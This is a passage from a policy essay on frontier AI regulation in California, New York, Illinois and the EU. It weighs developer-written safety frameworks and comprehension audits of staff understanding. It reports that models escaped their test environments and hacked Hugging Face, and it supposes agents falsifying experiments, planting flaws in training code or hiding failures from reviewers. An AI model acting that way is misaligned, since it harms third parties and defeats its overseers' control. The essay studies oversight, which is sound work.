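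None of the four regimes lets the public comment on a developer's draft framework, and none creates the third party with its own right to prosecute that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. Members of the public may report incidents to the states. In Europe, civil society groups took part in drafting the Code, as the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records, but they have no formal role when a developer writes its own framework under the Code.

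### Changing the rules

A developer in any of the three states must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs no permission, and the text of the laws does not stop it from making the change before publishing it. A developer that foresees breaking one of its own rules can therefore weaken the rule in advance. It would be discouraged somewhat by having to give its reasons publicly and by the state laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In Braithwaite's model, the agency would have compared the new rule with the old one and could have refused it.

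The Code puts more conditions on changes. A signatory must keep its framework state of the art and explain each update in a changelog. It must also reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a material change in how the signatory develops its models that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. A rapid shift of research work to AI agents might qualify, though the signatory would be the first to judge whether it does.

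### Who checks that developers comply

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while public bodies verify their claims. The state's law, SB 53, provides more clearly for the trust than for the verification. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office also reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. New York's law doesn't give its new office these powers either, though the office must agree to any change in the reporting schedule.

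CSIS found that an early version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, which lawmakers removed after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Both laws instead require developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

The Illinois act kept the audit duty. A large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance, including whether it follows its framework. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking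 and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. This resembles the main job of Braithwaite's government inspectors, but a private firm does the checking, and a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so a developer can pass by meeting a low standard that it set itself.

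The EU Code provides for outside testing of models. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or they cannot find suitable evaluators despite starting to look early enough. After release, they must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to their most capable models, and may not retaliate against those who publish findings in line with the Code's conditions. These rules give outsiders some of the information that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have, but not the power to prosecute.

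The Code suggests an internal company structure close to Braithwaite's compliance group. A board committee oversees risk, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. An internal audit function gives the board a further check. A signatory that follows this structure, as far as its risks warrant, is presumed to have met the Code's requirement for clear responsibilities.

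None of the regimes copies Braithwaite's requirement that a compliance director tell the government when managers overrule the compliance group. California and Illinois protect staff who choose to report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Kodama and Chen note that California's general labour law also protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of SB 53. Protecting employees who choose to report is still a much weaker safeguard than making it a crime for a director not to. New York's final law has no whistleblower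 protections.

### What a breach costs

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

Penalties in the other states are not much higher. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first, or about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York's original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, but lawmakers cut them to bring the law closer to California's. The $30 million penalty would have equalled about four hours of revenue.

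A developer deciding whether to skip a costly safety test would also allow for the chance of escaping punishment. If it expects to pay the maximum half the time, the expected penalty for one violation is

0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

A day's delay to a major release could easily cost more than that. It is unclear how courts will count violations, and the fines for a long series of them might add up. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but what a breach will cost in practice is still unknown. For a company of this size, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

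The enforcement pyramid in these states is therefore very short. It lacks a top, whereas Scott's "broken pyramid" lacks a middle. If persuasion fails, the Attorney General can seek a modest fine in court, but the acts provide no power to suspend a model's release, order a developer to rewrite its framework or stop a training run.

The EU's enforcement pyramid allows heavier sanctions than California's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, the maximum would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times California's. But the fine is for violating the Act,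 so the Commission could not impose it just by showing that a developer had broken a promise in its framework.

### The incidents that California's law did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's reporting threshold.

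The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts. Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is closest to the July events. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it.

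New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. Both require reports within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, but the deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition. If their officials interpret it as California's officials did, the same hack would go unreported there too.

It is less clear whether Europe's rules cover a model that escapes during internal testing. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one is injured, and it treats development before release as part of a model's lifecycle. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion applies to the escaped model.

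Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, responded that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier bill he vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

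The amendment would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would do less about an agent that falsifies an experiment or plants a flaw in the next model's training code, because those acts need not involve an outside company. SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, and those descriptions are binding. OpenAI's request would expand what developers monitor, but it would not give the state any say over whether their frameworks are good enough.

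### Federal proposals

Federal law could override state AI laws before Illinois's framework duty begins. A December 2025 executive order from President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override them. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies California's and New York's laws as possible prime targets for a challenge. Congress dropped an earlier proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

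The administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but this access depends on the companies' consent.

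By October, Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. Politico published it, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would add the drastic sanction that the state laws lack, but the threshold is so high that the government could rarely use it. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has since promised to revise that wording.

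A federal law's effect on enforced self-regulation depends on what it puts in place of the state rules. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Congress could remove that condition by pre-empting the act as well.

### Whether any regime reaches staff understanding

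None of the four requires a developer's staff to understand the AI research they approve. The state laws come closest where they cover internal governance and internal use. They require a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model will get around its oversight, but the developer may manage that risk entirely with monitoring software. Ziosi and colleagues list the full automation of AI research among the challenges California has yet to address.

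The EU Code requires a signatory to tell the AI Office how it uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. The Code's examples of other information for the Office include whether a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. The Office can therefore learn a good deal about how much of its research a developer has automated without learning whether anyone at the company can explain the results.

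The Code sets a standard of competence for the teams that test models for dangerous capabilities. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and teams should have at least 20 business days for most tests. These requirements for credentials and time apply to evaluators rather than to the researchers who supervise agents. The Code also lists anonymous surveys among the signs of a healthy risk culture, if they show that staff understand the company's framework. But an employee could know the framework well and still be unable to understand the software code it is supposed to govern.

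Article 14 is the part of the AI Act that deals most directly with human understanding. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Those people usually work for the organisation that uses the finished system, rather than the company that developed it. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include an agent that writes training code inside an AI company.

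Article 14 shows that legislators are willing to require human understanding by law, but it does not specify how well a person must understand a system or how anyone would test that understanding.

A developer could set itself a binding target under existing laws. If it wrote into its Californian framework that named staff must be able to explain every major change to its training process, the Attorney General could penalise it for breaking that promise. New York's office might use its rule-making power to ask developers to report on this. But a developer that volunteered such a target would take on a legal risk that its rivals avoided, and it could later drop the target by publishing a justification within 30 days.

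## What a legal target for human understanding would contain

No frontier AI law or published safety framework yet sets a target for how well staff must understand AI research. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen related metrics for tracking automated research, including how researchers spend their time and how many defects get past review, but none measures what anyone understands. Anyone drafting a target today would have to rely mainly on two academic papers from 2026, one on why oversight needs a minimum of understanding and one on how to examine staff for it.

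### What a target has to settle

A usable target must specify whose understanding counts, what they must understand and how deeply, how they show it, and what happens if they fall short. Each choice can make the target much stricter or looser.

A developer could examine the person who instructed the agents, the manager who approved the result or the whole team. Many competent teams would fail if one named person had to explain everything, because specialists divide large projects between them. It is more realistic to require only that somebody can explain each part, but the company then loses part of its understanding whenever one of those people resigns.

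The object of understanding matters just as much. A rule about every code change would require staff to understand many trivial edits, yet would not cover an agent's decision to run one experiment instead of another. A rule about "the research programme" might be satisfied by an executive's slides. The target would also need to specify the depth of understanding, since "familiar with the change" and "able to predict how the change could fail" are very different standards.

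Proof of understanding that takes little effort is rarely convincing. A signed declaration takes a minute and shows little, and someone who has never read the code can have an AI write a good explanation of it. An oral examination is harder to fake but takes up the time of scarce experts. The target should also specify when the understanding must exist, because a researcher could pass an examination by studying a change the night before, without having understood it when approving it.

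Finally, missing the target could lead to a note to the board, a fine or a halt to the work. A company under pressure will ignore a target that has no consequences, but staff who could lose their jobs for missing it will hide what they don't know.

### The point at which oversight becomes empty

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding that a person working with AI in a given role must keep to oversee the work meaningfully. They argue that below this threshold people can still approve results but can no longer judge or correct them, which they call "empty oversight".

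The threshold consists of three abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for the loss of another. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has raised a model's test score. Verification is the ability to find what is wrong with the claim, for example that the test questions had leaked into the training data. Reconstruction is the ability to work out how the agent arrived at the score, under time pressure and without relying on an AI's summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that the evidence is too thin to justify a large training run, and to stop the run or refer the decision to someone else.

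According to Lin and colleagues, nobody notices at first when people lose these abilities, because the tests still pass and the AI compensates for what its users have forgotten. The loss shows only when something unusual happens and someone has to work out which assumption failed. More reliable AI does not solve this, because rarer failures give people less practice and fewer warnings.

For each role, Lin and colleagues would write down what a person must still understand, how to check it without AI help and what failure looks like. Software engineers would have to know the assumptions behind the code, the conditions that must always hold and the ways it can fail, but they would not have to remember a programming language's syntax. One suggested check is to plant a bug and ask the engineer to diagnose it. A sign of failure is that engineers now debug by handing the problem back to the AI.

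Lin and colleagues base their claim that oversight collapses suddenly on reasoning and earlier research into automation. They give no unit for understanding and do not locate the threshold for any real job. If understanding wears away gradually instead, legislators could still set a legal minimum, but they would be choosing a point on a continuous scale, as they do with speed limits.

Lin and colleagues also say that the threshold "is not a regulatory proposal" and treat it as a condition for holding anyone accountable. If people in a role cannot meet it, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the role or give the responsibility to someone who can. A law would have to decide which of these is acceptable, because moving responsibility to an executive may be fairer to the researcher but does not help anyone find the bug.

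### How auditors choose what to examine

Bodkin and colleagues turn this principle into a procedure, the comprehension audit. They designed it for outside auditors who spend months inside a developer. These auditors would need the technical skill of subject experts and onboarding like that of new researchers. They would see source code, research plans and the allocation of computing power, and would get alerts before major releases. Auditors would rotate so the same people do not always examine the same teams.

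The unit they examine is a "contribution", a meaningful piece of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

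Auditors have a set number of audits for each period and wide discretion over what to audit. They may pick a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because a proxy measure, such as a drop in review comments, suggests that nobody is reading the code. To prepare, they read the code, the results and the records of past decisions without telling the team. If these show that staff were closely involved, or if the risk is low, the auditors may drop the audit and file a report explaining why. They cannot drop a randomly selected audit.

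### The examination

The team learns of the audit only when the auditors are ready to schedule a meeting, and the meeting must take place too soon for anyone to make up for a real lack of understanding. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can call in others who played a material part. The meeting has a time limit, for example ninety minutes, and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work.

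Bodkin and colleagues set three depths of understanding and apply them to the team collectively.

| Required depth | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the research process | At least one contributor can answer each question adequately |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of results | At least one contributor has given each question due consideration |
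| Limited | Model internals; root causes of a model's behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field in general understands |

They illustrate the method with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In the first, a team of five has built software that tries out different training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader replies that the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore outrank a finished one. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the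 team fails.

In the second case, an engineer saw a benchmark result swing by six points and could not tell which of three possible causes was behind it. The engineer ran the test again, got a normal result and shipped the report. When questioned, the engineer admits having no good reason for discarding the first run. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer knows what the team did and what remains unexplained. Bodkin and colleagues want the grade to measure only understanding, so that staff have no reason to hide mistakes. A developer could meet such a target while doing poor research, as long as its staff understood the research.

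### Grades, pauses and appeals

A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. Auditors give a conditional pass when a gap in the team's understanding concerns a less important part of the work, or arose because a colleague left. A manager then has to close the gap by a deadline. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a team could have about two months after an expert leaves to regain the understanding it needs to keep building on that person's work.

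One critical gap is enough for a failure. The contributors then stop developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. If the meeting does not take place in time, the auditors record "Unable to Assess", and the same restrictions apply until it does. The company should not, however, discipline individual researchers or record the failure in their performance reviews.

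Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can then appeal to an audit review board. If the law required these audits, the board might be a regulator. Otherwise it could be a body that accredits auditors or an oversight team within the company. The board can order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second one. Restrictions stay in force during the appeal, so a developer cannot appeal just to release a model on schedule.

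The company's own research and engineering leaders are responsible for carrying out the pause, while auditors monitor whether they do. Unless a law backs the audit, leaders who ignore a failure risk only their reputation and relationship with the auditors.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small sample of the work, so a target needs a number of audits as well as a pass mark. Let p be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. The chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − p. If the results are independent of one another, the chance that n contributions all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

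1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

From this Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a developer would need.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

In the middle row, p is 0.1. The chance of passing all 22 audits is 0.9²², or about 0.098, so the chance of failing at least one is about 90%. With 21 audits it would be just over 89%, so 22 is the smallest number that reaches 90%.

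A clean result is weaker evidence than it may look. If a tenth of a developer's work would fail, 22 random audits would still find nothing about one time in ten. The formula also covers only the failures that auditors recognise. If they missed half of the teams that should fail, the effective p would be 5%, and the chance of catching at least one failure would drop to about 68%. Contributions from one team may also share the same weakness, in which case auditing that team repeatedly would reveal less about the rest of the company than the formula implies.

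Bodkin and colleagues estimate how much work a trial with 22 audits would take. Two outside auditors would work full-time for three months, a total of about 1,000 hours. The developer's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting time spent introducing the auditors to the company and giving them access to its systems. The staff time is small for a company of this size. The auditors may be harder to find, since developers compete to hire people with the same skills.

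### Who would set the pass mark

Bodkin and colleagues want each developer's safety framework to set out the operating details of the audits, "including accountability and thresholds", how the company responds to failures, and when the consequences escalate. But they hold that the standard of comprehension should be the same however deep the audit is and whichever organisation conducts it.

These positions are compatible if the framework only applies a common standard. One developer might give its teams three weeks to repair a gap and another might give them six, while auditors at both use the same grading rules. But "thresholds" could also include the pass mark. A developer that wrote a low pass mark into its framework would change the standard, even if every auditor applied that mark consistently.

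The grading rules that Bodkin and colleagues supply leave some room for this. For example, a team fails on software if it has "significant gaps" in explaining how the code behaves, and someone has to decide which gaps are significant. Auditors and delegates from the research organisation they examine would periodically revise the rules and thresholds together. This would bring in practical knowledge but also give the developer influence over its own test. In the medium term, Bodkin and colleagues favour laws that require audits by accredited outsiders. A legislature adopting the idea would have to choose between setting one pass mark for all developers and letting an agency approve a different one for each.

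### One invented target under three systems

Suppose a large developer adds the following target, invented here as an example, to its safety framework:

> Before the company uses a change to its training process in a large training run, the staff who approved the change must be able to explain, between them and without help from AI, what it does, why they chose it and how it could fail. Each quarter an outside auditor will question the staff responsible for 22 randomly chosen changes. If they cannot explain a change, the company will not release any model that depends on it until they can.

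The wording answers all the basic questions, but it does not cover the software that tests and monitors models, and the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose three of the first 22 examinations go badly, one of the three changes has gone into a model due out the following week, and the company releases the model anyway.

**California.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require a developer to adopt this target, but once the target is in the framework, the Attorney General can sue over the release. The three bad examinations might be violations too, because the company promises in the first sentence that staff will be able to explain each change. If a court counted all four separately, the maximum penalty would be $4 million. To avoid that risk, the company could promise only to hold the examinations and act on the results. If the company had publicly claimed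 to be following its framework, that claim could be a further violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The Attorney General could not stop the model's release. The office may not hear about the failures either, because the developer does not have to publish the auditor's findings. The developer may also redact parts of the published framework to protect trade secrets, although it must keep the full text for five years. The most likely source of information would be an employee who came forward. The developer could also have deleted the last sentence of the target before the release.

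**The European Union.** If the developer has signed the EU Code, the AI Office receives the full target. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) also requires each signatory to review its framework regularly and record every instance in which it did not follow it, with the reasons. If there is a risk of further breaches, the company must plan how to prevent them. The release should therefore appear in the company's own records, which the Commission can demand to see. The review must also consider whether the framework suits how the company expects to develop models over the next twelve months. A company planning to hand more research to agents would have to consider whether 22 examinations a quarter were still enough.

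Proof that three teams could not explain their work would help the Commission show a violation of the AI Act, but would not be enough by itself. The target might have more effect on other developers. If examinations proved useful at one company, the AI Office could use the Code's state-of-the-art requirement to ask the others why they had none.

Under **Braithwaite's full model**, a regulator would read the target before it took effect. If the statutory minimum required staff to be able to explain, unaided, any change that could affect a model's safety, the regulator would have to send this draft back, because it leaves out the monitoring software. The regulator could also object to the company choosing its own auditor, and outside groups could argue for more examinations. After approval, the company could not delete an inconvenient sentence without the regulator's consent.

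If management decided to release the model despite the failed examination, the head of the compliance group would have to tell the agency, which could then escalate from a warning to prosecution or suspension of the company's licence.

The compliance group could also check understanding in ways that are difficult for outsiders. Braithwaite describes a quality manager at a drug company whose laboratory staff routinely found products to be at full strength. The manager suspected that if a test showed 80%, the staff would assume an error and write down 100%, so the manager periodically slipped weak samples into the batch to see whether anyone would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this. At an AI developer, the compliance group could plant a flaw in an agent's code and see whether the people who approve the change notice it, much as Lin and colleagues suggest.

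Approval takes time, however. In 1973, according to figures Braithwaite cites, the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party had full standing. A developer's research methods could change several times in 29 months. Braithwaite expects rules written for a single company to be quicker to revise than general ones, because changing them sets no precedent for other companies. The agency would still need officials who could tell whether a new target suited the new methods.

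## The case that developer-written targets would strengthen oversight

No government has a standard for how well people should understand AI research, and most of the people who could write one work for a handful of companies. If governments wait until they can write it themselves, developers' staff may lose much of their understanding in the meantime. Supporters of developer-written targets would therefore require companies to write their own targets now and have public officials focus on judging and enforcing them.

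Braithwaite made a similar case in 1982 for drug companies, coal mines and other industries. Some of his arguments apply to AI research better than others.

### Rules that fit the developer

A single rule for every company tends to be very long or very vague, and can still be too strict for some and too lax for others. Executives at leading drug firms complained to Braithwaite that government regulations sometimes forced them to use quality control methods they considered second-best.

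The same could happen with human understanding. An obvious government rule would require a person to review every code change, but Bodkin and colleagues expect that developers may move from code review to other ways of following what agents produce. Researchers who rebuild a few key experiments by hand might learn more than colleagues who skim thousands of code changes, but only the skimming would satisfy the rule.

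Braithwaite also draws on a formal result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a uniform standard can make overall performance worse, because some firms will find the stricter standard so expensive that they prefer to risk the penalty. In an invented example with two developers, a developer that ignores the rule expects to pay $5 million in penalties each quarter, and its staff can explain only 10% of the changes they approve.

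| | Quarterly cost if staff can explain 50% of changes | Quarterly cost if staff can explain 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $2 million | $4 million |
| Developer B | $4 million | $9 million |

If the law requires 50%, A and B both comply. If it requires 80%, A complies but B pays the penalty instead, and the average falls from 50% to 45%. A regulator that approved a target of 80% for A and 50% for B would raise the average to 65%. An expected penalty above $9 million would also bring B up to 80%, but current state laws allow far smaller penalties for a single violation.

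But the regulator would have to know B's costs, which B has an incentive to exaggerate. B's costs may also be high because its research is harder to follow. If so, the developer with the easier target could be the more dangerous one.

### Faster revision and room to experiment

When scientists discover a new industrial carcinogen, an agency that writes one rule for every company may spend years hearing objections from different industries. Braithwaite would have the agency order every company to write its own stricter rule at once. Companies willing to act would follow their new rules while the agency argued with the rest. Similarly, if researchers found that AI agents were hiding failed experiments in a way human reviewers missed, a regulator could tell every developer to revise its target within weeks.

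A regulator may not need many officials to approve developers' targets. American mine safety officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most company plans in a couple of person-days, although innovative ones took up to thirty. If ten AI developers each revised their targets four times a year, and each revision took thirty person-days to approve, the total would be 1,200 person-days a year, enough work for five or six full-time officials. It would be harder to find officials who can judge the targets than to pay their salaries.

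Company-written rules also leave room to experiment. One developer might give staff oral exams, while another plants bugs in agents' code to see who notices. Braithwaite admits that some innovations will work worse than the methods they replace, and relies on vigilant regulators and lawsuits by victims to limit the damage. Lawsuits would help less here, because a gap in a research team's understanding may have no identifiable victim until something goes badly wrong.

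### Wider coverage and better-informed inspectors

Companies can pay for far more inspection than the state can. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45% of its members. The following year, government inspectors inspected 5.5% of the dealers who were not members. At an Australian drug factory that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the parent company usually came twice a year, unannounced, and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

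Company inspectors also know more about where to look. One drug executive said that employees were told to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, whereas the company's compliance staff "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer". Braithwaite describes a medical director who suspected a scientist of running ten trials of a drug and inventing the results of ninety more. The director could quietly check how many animals the scientist had taken from the store and how much of the drug was gone. At an AI developer, a compliance group could check whether the person who approved a change had opened the file.

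This argument applies especially to human understanding, because lawyers may have coached the staff an outsider questions. California's recent experience suggests how hard it can be to get information from a developer. In November 2026, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over hacks its models had carried out that summer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. If a state struggles to learn about a major incident, it is unlikely to find out on its own whether a research team understands its own code.

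But company inspectors could lose their advantage as AI agents take over the research. A compliance group that relies on an AI's summary of the code may know little more than the people it is checking.

Braithwaite also found, in studies of fifty large companies, that their internal rules covered many more hazards than government regulations did. The state could therefore extend the law's reach by enforcing those rules. This approach works less well for human understanding, because no frontier developer has published a target for it that the state could enforce.

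### Commitment to one's own rules

A senior executive at a drug company in Australia told Braithwaite that if the firm fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. Companies that write their own rules have less of an excuse for this attitude. Braithwaite cites research showing that people accept decisions more readily, and carry them out better, when they have helped make them. Mine safety officials also believed that companies were committed to the special rules they had successfully petitioned for, and so rarely broke them.

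Those mining companies had asked for their rules, however, while AI developers would write targets because the law forced them to. Braithwaite concedes that a company will feel less committed if the agency rejects its first draft. A regulator that often uses its veto will get stricter targets, but developers will be less enthusiastic about them.

Legal backing can also help managers who already want their staff to understand more. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that companies struggle to make workers wear safety helmets until managers can say that the government requires it. A research director who wants staff to slow down and read what the agents have written is in a similar position, especially when the company is racing others. There is also some evidence that accountability changes behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people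 who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully and deferred to it less. This evidence supports a duty to understand the work, whoever writes the target.

### Trust but verify

The most developed argument for starting with companies' own rules comes from California. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and independent outsiders check it. SB 53 later followed this approach.

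Bommasani and colleagues cite historical cases in which companies publicly contradicted their own research. Tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful, although their studies had confirmed it. ExxonMobil called global warming projections speculative while its researchers were predicting warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. In both cases, the public had no reliable way to learn what the companies knew. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but insufficient, because a company can still misrepresent the evidence.

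The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, November 2026) argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting too soon may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as the information infrastructure for future policy.

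The dilemma is acute for human understanding because nobody knows how much of it staff need to catch dangerous errors. Suppose one developer required a researcher to explain every major change, and another had its teams rebuild one experiment in twenty by hand. After two years, a regulator could compare how many serious faults each method had caught and missed, and use the results to write a statutory minimum. Bodkin and colleagues say that even their own grading rules are immature and need refining through use, and targets that developers had to meet would provide that use.

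Developers also have a reason to begin early. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and that the resulting security weaknesses proved very hard to fix later. A developer may find it just as hard to recover its staff's understanding of a training system after several generations of agents have rewritten it.

There is little evidence so far that California's approach leads to better rules. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 after the July hacks shows roughly how the process should work, except that the law had not required the company to disclose its hack. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's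 suspicions. Anyone who defends self-set targets on "trust but verify" grounds should therefore want much more verification than California now has.

### Precise promises are easier to enforce

California's suit against OpenAI shows how much a court may have to decide when a duty is broad. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. OpenAI can call experts to dispute which safeguards were necessary and how much protection is adequate.

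A complaint about a specific promise is much simpler. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not done so for its latest releases. Lawyers may disagree about the legal consequences, but anyone can check whether OpenAI published the assessments.

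For this reason, Braithwaite expected precise company rules to lead to more convictions. They would also be simpler than general rules, so company lawyers would have fewer loopholes to exploit. If managers had overruled the compliance group, its report would give prosecutors strong evidence and show them which insiders to question.

Only part of a target for understanding would be as easy to enforce as a promise to publish a document. A court can establish whether an auditor questioned the staff responsible for 22 changes. It would still have to judge whether the staff explained those changes adequately, but that is a narrower judgement than deciding what "adequate oversight" means for the whole company.

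Precision also has drawbacks. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one warned about limits on automated research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they adapt less well, go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Enforced self-regulation offers a way to combine the two. The statute could require that staff understand any work that affects safety, and each developer would turn this requirement into a precise rule that it could revise with the regulator's approval.

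### Comparing developers and raising the standard

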